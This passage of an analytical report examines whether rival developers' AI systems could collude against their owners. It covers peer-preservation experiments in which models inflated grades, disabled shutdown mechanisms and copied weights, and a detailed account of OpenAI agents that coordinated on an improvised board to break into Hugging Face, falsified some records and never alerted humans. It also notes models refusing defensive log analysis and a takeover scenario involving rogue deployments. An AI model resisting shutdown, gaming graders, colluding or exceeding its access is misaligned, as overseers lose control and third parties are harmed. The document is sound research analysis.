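Two participants, Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* in September 2026. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure, The Straits Times reports. Jiang would bar AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would add protections for energy, finance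 and healthcare. Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different amounts of automation.

Jiang's other main proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. One government could use it to tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. In the example above, a call after step 2 might have prevented the later steps. But Chinese officials refused to answer American calls on the existing military hotline in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has written that Chinese officials will not communicate in a crisis until their leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days.

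Neither government has publicly endorsed the Brookings–Tsinghua proposals, although official talks have covered some of the same topics. The two governments announced an incident channel at their September summit. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as an aim of the next talks, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

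After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). This goes further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But an automatic decision to disable a few servers, which starts the chain in the example, might not count as "major".

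Checking compliance would be difficult. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, points out in a reply to Sisson that an outside observer can hardly tell a drone with AI from one without it, and that the same software may run on civilian and military networks. Inspections to find out could expose both sides' secrets. Kahl suggests more modest steps, such as giving notice of military exercises that involve AI and requiring a person to authorise any use of weapons in routine encounters at sea or in the air.

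Kahl also proposes that both countries promise never to use AI to fake messages on their crisis lines, and agree on ways to verify text and voices. A hotline between people can stop a mistaken retaliation, but if governments let AI systems run it to save time, those systems will have a direct, trusted channel that they could use to collude.

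## Whether models from rival developers protect each other

In Payne's war games, no move allowed a model to side with another AI against the people it worked for. Potter and colleagues (2026), computer scientists at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, gave models that chance by setting them ordinary office tasks that would lead to another AI's shutdown if done properly. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, they report that all eight models sometimes disobeyed instructions in order to protect the other AI, which they call the peer. Five of the models were American (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5) and three were Chinese (GLM 4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1).

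### Tasks that would shut another AI down

In every task, the model worked for a fictional company called OpenBrain and had to follow its written policies.

| Task | Why doing it properly harms the peer | How models protected the peer |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the peer's finances or its answers to test questions | Its true result is below the cut-off for shutdown | Gave it a passing grade |
| Grade the peer's answers, with access to the shutdown settings | Same | Switched off the shutdown mechanism |
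| Grade the peer and shut it down if it fails, sometimes under supervision | Same | Followed the policy more often under supervision |
| Move or delete files on a server that is about to close | The peer's weights are on that server | Copied the weights to another server |

No instruction mentioned protecting the peer. In the main version, the model learned about the peer from a summary of 47 rounds of cooperation games that the two had supposedly played. The summary gave a friendly peer a trust score of 9.5 out of 10, a neutral one 5.2 and a hostile one 2.1.

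Because some models grade generously anyway, the researchers also ran the grading tasks with no shutdown policy and counted only the extra inflated grades that appeared when a shutdown was at stake.

Google's models had the highest rates of protection. Gemini 3 Flash switched off the shutdown mechanism for a friendly peer 99.7% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a friendly peer's weights in up to 97% of trials, according to *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Each figure is a peak for one model in one task, not a typical rate. *LLMs Will Protect Each Other if Threatened, Study Finds* (Gizmodo) reports that GLM 4.7 relied most consistently on false grades. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most likely to refuse openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the peer deserved an appeals process. Models protected peers less often after a hostile history,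 but every model in an early version of the study still protected hostile peers to some degree.

Having a peer also made models more likely to protect themselves. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when it had information about a peer and in 1% when it did not. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports a similar jump in a separate experiment, from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. But the behaviour is not universal, because the responses of Yang's four models also included full compliance with shutdown.

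### The protector and the peer shared a developer

The study did not test whether AIs in general look after each other, although its results seem to suggest that they do. The same team's follow-up, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes the standard setup, which it reuses from the first study. The two agents have names such as Gemini Agent 1 and Gemini Agent 2, so the protector and the peer belong to the same model family, and no model had the opportunity to protect a rival developer's model. The peer was also only a name and some files, with no second AI running, and in the scenario both agents worked for the same company.

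The follow-up adds a version in which the two Gemini models and Claude Haiku 4.5 each had a peer called Gemini, Claude, Llama or Alpha, a fictional model. This tests whether a shared name matters. Even a high rate of protection would be weak evidence about rival powers, because the test included no Chinese models and both agents still had the same owner.

### How models treat other developers' models

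*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) provides better evidence. In it, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo of Anthropic tested how Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 treated each other in seven work situations. In one, a model had filled the queue for a shared computer, and a new agent could not run anything unless the model gave up some of its places. In another, a peer complained on a message board that it was stuck on a mathematical proof.

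Claude helped, comforted or protected the other model 38% of the time, and the other four models did so 27–32% of the time. Four of the five possible recipients came from rival developers, so models do favours for rivals' models. Claude and Gemini treated their own families better than other families, while Grok treated other Grok models worse. On average, the gap between how models treated their own family and other families was at most 13 percentage points.

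Most of these favours were small, and some of the agents behaved badly. When Kimi would not give up its places in the queue, a Gemini agent sent it a fake system message saying the simulation was over and it should cancel its jobs. The models generally recognised such tricks.

Cassel and colleagues found that in a purchasing task, whether Claude gave resources to another agent depended more on the agent's name than on its underlying model. Claude gave resources 51% of the time to GPT-5.5 labelled as Claude Opus 4.8, but only 15% of the time to a real Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5. Claude usually explained its generous decisions as efficient and its selfish ones as a focus on its own task, without mentioning the name.

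Family names also divide larger groups of agents. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) put 9 to 25 agents from American and Chinese open-weight model families in games where they had to agree on a leader or on whom to remove. When the agents could see each other's family names, they formed factions by family, and the average success rate fell from 96% to 81%. The factions followed the labels even when the researchers shuffled the names or replaced them with colours, and disappeared when there were no labels.

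This gives the argument from rivalry some support, since a visible difference in origin made cooperation harder. But an AI that wanted a foreign partner could hide its origin by giving a false name.

A label may also matter less when cooperating means giving something up. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) found that the large effect of a bare group label collapsed once an agent could keep the points for itself. Agents favoured their group mainly because they had seen its members favour each other, and stronger models gave more weight to an individual's record when it conflicted with the group's. An American system might therefore trust a Chinese system with a good record. However, Claude's bias in the purchasing task persisted even when acting on it meant giving something up, perhaps because the labels named real models that Claude had expectations about.

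A model could also treat AIs in general as its group. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that models' tendency to go along with their own group increased most when the majority were fellow AIs. It also notes that developers write much more about how models should treat users than about how they should treat other AIs.

### Why a model might spare another AI

Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley research, told Kahn that her team did not know what caused the behaviour. The models may be imitating people, who often protect friends and strangers in stories and in real life. The researchers suggested a general aversion to harming other agents, or "perhaps something resembling AI solidarity" (Fortune, 2026).

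The models may also have been role-playing, especially Gemini. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* found that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of its simulated scenarios. One major cause was that they recognised a scenario as fictional and played a misaligned AI. The name OpenBrain might encourage this, because the company in *AI 2027* whose own AI deceives it is also called OpenBrain. Potter's team later repeated the tests with the names of the models' real developers.

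The wording of the prompts may also have contributed. Google DeepMind researchers had found that models rarely schemed to save themselves when prompts no longer stressed the importance of their goals. Song said her team's prompts contained no such language, but the team did tell the model to develop a coherent plan and said it did not need permission to complete its task. The follow-up describes this text as encouraging agency and includes a test without it.

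An independent replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, makes special loyalty to AIs look less likely. It kept the friendly or hostile history but replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, it found no significant difference between protection of the human and protection of the AI. The models may be generally reluctant to harm anyone they have worked with, although they could also be role-playing.

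The replication confirmed that models protect friendly peers more than hostile ones, but it did not confirm the size of the effect. With 50 runs per condition, its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, but its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash in the same setup, possibly because Google had changed the model, in which case the 99.7% figure describes an earlier version.

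The behaviour changed a lot with circumstances, so it does not look like one stable goal of protecting other AIs that all the developers' models have acquired. Such a goal would be the most worrying explanation. More reasoning increased the behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, larger models generally did it less, though the decline was not steady. Still, Kimi K2.5 was not simply misunderstanding the task, because in almost all the cases where it disobeyed, its written reasoning acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification.

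### Sparing another AI and joining it in an attack

A model can spare a peer by itself, without a communication channel or a trusted partner, using only the access its task already provides. In the tests, the result was usually a false grade or an extra copy of a file. A joint attack would require the model to harm people, rely on another system to do its part, and accept a much greater risk of being caught.

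The models' willingness to disobey is relevant to one of the five requirements for a joint attack, that the AIs have goals their owners do not control. Some models also risked other damage. In one run where the second server had little free space, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to delete the company's archive of customer transactions. But if models are as reluctant to harm people as they are to harm AIs, they should be less willing to join an attack that kills people.

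Sparing could also help a plot indirectly, by discouraging reports. In the earlier example with invented figures, five AIs that each had a 90% chance of joining would do better to report the plot, because joining was worth 0.079 and reporting 0.1. If an AI's reluctance to get the others shut down halved the value of reporting to 0.05, joining would become the better choice. Even an AI that took no part in the attack would remove one of the owners' main protections by staying silent.

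Cassel and colleagues note that nobody has yet shown that regard for other models leads to collusion. They also cite an Anthropic experiment in which groups of Claude agents colluded almost immediately when they had a private channel, but sabotaged one another when their objectives conflicted. That experiment and the July attack in which OpenAI's agents helped copies of themselves each involved only one developer's models.

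### How alike rival models are

Two systems might go wrong in the same way even if neither would protect the other. Rival developers train their models on much of the same public text, including stories about machines that rebel together. That text also includes a growing amount of writing by earlier AI models, so models learn from one another even when nobody plans it.

Kundu and colleagues cite research showing that models from different companies resemble each other in their errors, their creative work and their weakness to adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model misbehave. An input that defeats one developer's safeguards can therefore sometimes defeat a rival's. An attacker could use such an input to turn an American and a Chinese system against their owners without any agreement between the systems. Similarity also supports acausal coordination, in which systems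 cooperate without communicating because each predicts that the other will make the same decision.

Measuring similarity is harder than counting how often two models agree, because two good models will agree on most questions simply by being right. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore compare the overlap in models' mistakes with the overlap that chance would produce. A simplified example shows the idea. Suppose two models each get 900 of 1,000 questions right:

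| | Mistakes unrelated | Mistakes overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 860 |
| Only one right | 180 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 60 |
| Similarity beyond chance | 0 | 0.56 |

In the second column, both models are right or both are wrong on 92% of questions, compared with the 82% expected by chance. The score is the extra agreement divided by the most extra agreement possible, or (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56. Identical patterns of mistakes would score 1.

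Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. Both findings are reasons to doubt that one developer's AI can check another's. An American system reviewing a Chinese system's code may miss the same flaws and rate the code too highly, even if it isn't trying to help the Chinese system.

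### Distillation and hidden traits

Developers deliberately make models more alike through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of distillation involving nearly 200 million exchanges. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 200 billion, or 1.3% of the 15.5 trillion tokens that Moonshot reported using for the initial training of Kimi K2. That share probably understates the influence of these exchanges, because developers usually add such answers late in training, when they most affect how a model reasons and behaves.

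A model trained this way will copy habits that are visible in the answers. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues tested whether it can also pick up traits that nobody can see in them, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the method. Researchers tell a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and have it continue lists of numbers. They then train a student model on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes starts to name cats as its favourite animal.

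Cloud and colleagues found that traits passed this way only when the teacher and student had started from the same model or from closely matched weights. A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows why. Suppose its answer to a number question is *a* + *b*, and its fondness for cats is *b*. Teacher and student both start with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, and then the teacher's *b* rises to 1.2. The teacher now answers 2.2, and the student still answers 2. Standard training closes the gap by raising both of the student's weights to 1.1, which also raises its fondness for cats, although no question mentioned cats. In a model that started from different weights, *b* might control something else, so copying the same answers would not pass on the trait.

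This makes Claude unlikely to pass hidden traits to a separately built Chinese model, no matter how many of Claude's answers the developer collects. The risk is greater when both models started from the same weights. Cursor's Composer 2 started from a version of Kimi, so training it further on Kimi's answers could in principle pass on a trait that no filter would catch. Training a stolen model on the original's answers would carry the same risk.

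Even this risk may be smaller than it seems. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and adjusting a small set of added numbers. If that is right, developers who retrain all of a model's weights may not pass on hidden traits.

### Failing together without an agreement

Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes a way that many AI systems could turn against people without coordinating. Training might produce systems that seek influence and behave well because good behaviour gets them more of it. During a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack, some of them could for the first time gain more influence by breaking away from human control. Their failures would disrupt the economy and put other systems in conditions that their training had not covered,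 so those systems would start to fail too. Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure.

Rivalry between owners offers little protection against such a cascade, and a conflict between them could start it. American and Chinese systems might fail within days of each other without having exchanged any messages. Some would have failed anyway, but others might break away only because the earlier failures had weakened their owners, which would be close to tacit coordination.

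Overlapping mistakes make simultaneous failures much more likely. Suppose the American and Chinese warning systems each mistake 1% of ambiguous events, such as a third country's rocket launch, for an attack. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will misread one event in 10,000. If they share half their mistakes, both will misread one in 200, which is 50 times as many.

Testing both sides' models for the same faults could lower that figure, and making sure people can still run power grids and hospitals without AI would limit the damage. Organisations can also buy models from several developers so that one fault does not disable everything, but this protection will weaken if the models' mistakes keep becoming more alike.

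## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents found one another and together broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the American company that hosts AI models. No person told them to. These were real agents, whereas the AI in danger in the peer-preservation tests was only a name and some files. The agents all belonged to OpenAI, so this was not a joint attack by rival owners' systems, but it is the best-documented case of separate AI agents organising an attack by themselves.

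OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. An outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared the same day. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and how they reasoned.

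### From a request for help to an attack

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. Each agent had a task from ExploitGym, a test in which it must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. OpenAI turned off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other.

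Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other came from those 198. Agents that were stuck looked for other ways to get a passing score. On 8 July one of them, which later called itself PHASEONE10841, noticed that other agents were using the same internal service and left a request for help there. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on this improvised message board.

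The agents then exploited a series of security flaws to reach the internet and get into Hugging Face's systems. They hoped to find records there that would show them how to fool the automatic grader. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to calculate any flag, so they were not mainly looking for answers. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed the grader would also check whether they had used the specified flaw. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so they could have passed by handing in the flag.

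| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| 27 June | OpenAI's security staff link unusual activity to a message board, but let the test continue |
| 5–7 July | Repairs after an outage wipe the board, and testing resumes |
| 8 July | PHASEONE10841 starts a new board |
| 10 July | An agent posts working Hugging Face logins |
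| 11 July | Hundreds of agents join the attack and run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July | Many agents stop at the same moment, including the attack's main coordinators |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 13–19 July | Agents gain administrator access to a group of OpenAI's own research machines |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity and connects it to Hugging Face |

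About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at its height joined quickly. OpenAI found that the agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process, rather than a limit on how long the agents could run, probably ended many of the runs on 12 July. The attack therefore seems to have lost its coordinators by luck, a day before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents. OpenAI did not notice the attack until three days after Hugging Face had announced it, and Hugging Face could not at first identify whose model was responsible.

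### How the agents organised themselves

The agents divided up the work, with some searching for security flaws, others looking for logins, and a few spending much of their time coordinating. Each agent had a budget that limited how long it could run. When a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much bigger budget, PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and let it take over. The successor sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that received these assignments often passed parts of them on, and 9 of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random had received work that started with the successor.

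They also developed rules. HOLD asked others to wait, VETO blocked a proposal, and a shared resource could have an "owner", the only agent allowed to change it. In one case, a shared file vanished and its owner stopped answering. A teammate looked up how another agent had dealt with a similar absence, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. In another case, an agent asked the board to consent to or veto its plan to email a researcher for access to some data. A second agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first dropped the plan.

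For more than four days, the agents trusted messages on the board without any way to check who had sent them. Anyone on the board could post under any name, and on 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began to sign their messages with a secret key, so that others could confirm that two messages came from the same sender. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published keys, but they had signed only 429 messages.

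Signatures of this kind would not much help an American system determine whether its Chinese contact was really an intelligence officer. They prove that the sender has not changed, and an officer running a sting could use the same key throughout.

### Why they joined and took risks

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

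| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Getting logins or infrastructure that all could use | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

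Nobody checked these classifications in detail, but they suggest that most agents joined mainly to pass the test, and that concern for other agents was secondary. Elsewhere in the transcripts, though, agents often wrote that they wanted to help their "peers" or the "collective", and they shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. Few seem to have used what others posted on the board without contributing something themselves.

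Some agents risked their own tasks. One tried to force its environment to restart after another agent urged it to, so that the rest could learn whether this was possible. Its run ended, and the others warned each other not to repeat the test. The successor to PHASEONE10841 appointed recruiters to find volunteers for such experiments, preferably agents with little budget left. When one volunteer tried to delay, another agent argued that its score was already lost and that the result could save hundreds. The volunteer appears to have gone ahead.

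These sacrifices were small compared with the expected benefit if an agent cared about the group's results as well as its own. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing, and its experiment has a 10% chance of raising the chances of 100 other agents by 5 percentage points each. On average, it gives up 0.02 passes and adds 0.1 × 100 × 0.05 = 0.5 passes. Many of the volunteers also believed they would fail anyway, because they had already seen the flag in a way the grader would reject. A system that joined a plot against its owner might give up years of operation, and these experiments don't show that it would accept that.

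OpenAI thinks its agents' habit of communicating secretly came from training in teamwork. It trains some agents to delegate work to others and talk to them, and agents without permission to communicate began to do so too. Redwood Research had warned that this kind of training might have this effect. Rival developers also want agents that work in teams, so they could produce the same habit independently. Moonshot, for example, has trained versions of Kimi to direct swarms of other agents.

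### Nobody told a human

The agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and sometimes that it was unethical. A few refused to take part. But Wijk and colleagues found that such doubts rarely changed what an agent did. In all the transcripts, they found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting people, and none of these agents did so. Some agents reasoned that reporting was not their job, and others that they had no way to do it.

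This silence is less surprising because the agents were copies of only two models. If each of the 1,200 agents independently had a 1% chance of reporting the rest, the chance that none would is 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 170,000. If all copies of a model made the same choice, there would be only two independent choices, and the chance of silence would be 0.99², or 98%. The actual chance lies between these figures, because the copies did differ over whether to join. Twelve hundred agents from a dozen developers would probably have behaved less uniformly.

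A way for agents to report one another might also have helped. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind had 100 agents work on mathematics problems. Some learned to cheat, and the cheating spread quickly. Other agents tried to counter it but lacked the tools. Owners who hope that one system will expose another's plot need to give it somewhere to report and make clear that reporting is part of its job.

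### Where the coordination broke down

The agents on the board were far from acting as a single mind. They repeated one another's work, and the most active coordinator complained about it. One group kept sending data into a shared channel, which blocked another group's work, and ignored requests to pause. An agent once announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Another found that somebody had overwritten its file despite a HOLD. A run ended when its agent submitted an answer, so no agent submitted a flag to see the score and test the belief about the grader that had led them to Hugging Face.

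The agents also accepted goals from each other with little scrutiny. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face because the code might do real harm. Another posted "GO" with a deadline of six minutes, and the first treated this as permission and carried on. OpenAI concedes that its agents are not careful about whom they work with, and it is now training them to distrust unauthorised instructions.

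A weakness like this would make a half-ordered attack easier. If a confident order from a supposed colleague were enough, a government might be able to recruit its rival's agents without offering them anything. But an owner could use the same trick to test its own agents' loyalty, or to break up a plot by posting false orders to stop.

### One owner, one aim

The agents met several of Drexler's conditions for collusion unusually well:

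| What helps collusion | OpenAI's agents | American and Chinese systems |
|---|---|---|
| Few actors | About 1,200 agents, but only two models | Few leading developers, many copies |
| No single defector can ruin the plan | Agents could drop out, but one report to OpenAI might have stopped everything | Either system could warn its owner |
| Similar actors with shared aims | Near-copies taking the same test | Separate developers and opposed owners |
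| Free communication | A board that all could read and write | Easy for many commercial agents, hard for military ones |
| Repeated, visible actions | Tens of thousands of posts over five days | Likely in commerce, less so in a single secret attack |
| Common knowledge | Posts showed who was there and what they planned | Little, unless the systems share a forum |

The two models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. About 95% of the agents ran the research model. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so the attackers did not have to be identical. But OpenAI made both models and describes them as similar in scale.

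Having the same aim probably mattered more than being alike. Anthropic gave three groups of Claude agents conflicting instructions about which programming language to convert a Python system into. The groups attacked each other to compete for space on the machine, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026). OpenAI's agents had no such conflict, because one agent could pass without lowering another's score.

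In the earlier example with invented figures, five AIs had to divide control among themselves, so joining a plot was worth only 0.079 to each and reporting it was worth 0.1. If each could have the whole prize, as with a test score, joining would be worth 0.9⁴ × 0.6 = 0.39. OpenAI's agents therefore didn't have to bargain over how to share power or worry that a partner would keep it all. Such bargaining takes up most of the theory and fiction about rival AIs.

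The attack weakens the argument from rivalry in two ways. First, OpenAI failed to keep its agents apart even though it owned the machines on both sides of every barrier between them, whereas two rival governments would each control only their own side. Second, agents that had never met were sharing logins and taking orders within days, although one might have expected a commitment problem to slow them down. But nobody knows how they would have behaved towards another developer's agents if the two owners had been enemies. They also did not set out to seize power, which would have given them far more to lose and to fight over.

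### Cotra's warning

Cotra drew a much more alarming conclusion in a post a few days after the investigation appeared. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes Cotra's view that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra means a takeover that starts inside an AI company. Cotra thinks another jump of similar size in the agents' ambition, deceptiveness and cooperation could lead them to set up a rogue deployment, meaning copies that keep running inside the company without its knowledge. Cotra expects the most advanced agents to be able to do this by about the end of February 2027.

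From there, the hidden agents could recruit newer models and disable the systems meant to catch them. Meanwhile, the company would hand more of its work to AI. By the time the agents controlled the development of their successors, governments and armed forces might depend on them too.

A critic named Mitchell, quoted in Scientific American, objects, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." On this view, talk of AI going rogue distracts from the people who set up the test, and the more immediate danger is people who deliberately give capable agents the tools to do harm. OpenAI did ask the agents to hack, but only one program through one flaw, and the agents knew that Hugging Face was off limits.

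Mitchell's point about human decisions is harder to dismiss. OpenAI set impossible tasks, left off many of its protections and did not monitor the agents' reasoning during the test. It later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym. Its current monitoring system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. If so, much of the progress Cotra thinks the agents made depended on conditions a developer can change, at least for models no more capable than these.

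It is also unclear what scale the 50% figure is measured on. These agents were trying to pass a test, and most of their deception was aimed at a grader. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' actions, all of them apparently small trials. But investigators would rely on the same records to find out what an agent had done, so a technique developed to fool a grader could later fool them too. Cotra's warning is best read as a claim about how quickly such behaviour is growing, which cannot be measured from a single incident.

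It is still partly unclear what happened at OpenAI after 13 July, because the outside investigation stopped at that date. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Platformer, pointed out that public evidence does not rule out a hidden deployment or the agents stealing their own weights, though he doubted that either had happened. Satter and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that OpenAI said it had "not identified other activity matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face".

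Another reason for caution about the evidence is that Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to search it. They found that it often sided with the agents whose transcripts it was reading. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that several developers, not just one, see agents take routes nobody has authorised, even though the developers would gain billions by preventing it. The first of the five requirements for a joint attack is that the systems have goals their owners do not control. Hobbhahn's account suggests that two rivals' systems could meet this requirement at the same time more easily than the argument from rivalry supposes.

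### A Chinese model on the defenders' side

Hugging Face's investigators used a model from a rival country. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, they first gave the attack logs to Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The company ran it on its own machines, so the stolen logins in the logs did not have to leave the company. GLM-5.2 helped to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

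In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) argues that a ban on Chinese models would have deprived an American company of its best available defence. The House committees' proposals would not have stopped Hugging Face from using a Chinese model, since they cover only government systems, federal contractors and critical infrastructure. But they might leave a power company under attack with American models that refuse to help and Chinese models it is not allowed to use.

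The episode slightly supports using models from different developers. A model from another developer is less likely to share the attackers' blind spots, and in this case the Chinese model was also the only one that would do the work. The episode is not evidence that Chinese systems would side with people against American ones. Hugging Face ran this copy of the model and could shut it down, so for this report's purposes its owner was American. The model studied a record of what the agents had done, and there is no report that any agent tried to win it over.

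### Agents of different developers online

Agents from rival developers can already meet online. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. According to iAfrica, its early users mostly ran their agents on OpenClaw, a free program that can connect to models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and the agents could post and comment by themselves. Some posts were about secret languages and freedom from humans. But people could easily pose as agents or tell their agents what to write, so such posts are poor evidence of what AI systems would do unprompted.

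*Agents of Chaos* reports a more closely observed experiment that brought American and Chinese models together. Researchers gave six OpenClaw agents email accounts, a chat server and control of their own machines. The agents ran on either Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. The researchers recorded ten security breaches, in which agents leaked data or destroyed parts of their systems, and six cases of safe behaviour. They attributed the breaches to giving language models real tools and autonomy. One research team controlled all six agents.

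OpenAI's agents also found a meeting place on a German wiki. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had revealed it. According to Willison, programmers had largely abandoned the wiki when the agents began posting there on 24 May. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. When they noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. These agents had permission to use the web, and researchers told Fortune (2026) that they were probably a separate group from the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

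Agents built by Anthropic, another American developer, have also used public websites to reach agents they were not supposed to work with. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute saw copies of Mythos 5 coordinate across separate test runs through public code repositories, using GitHub accounts that other agents had created.

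There appears to be no confirmed case of agents from different developers coordinating against their owners, on Moltbook or elsewhere, but such coordination could be hard to identify. Axios reports in *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) that volunteers have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. The volunteers can read the messages, but for most of the sites they cannot tell whose agents wrote them. If an American and a Chinese agent had replied to each other on one of those pages, their developers would probably have to compare private records to find out.
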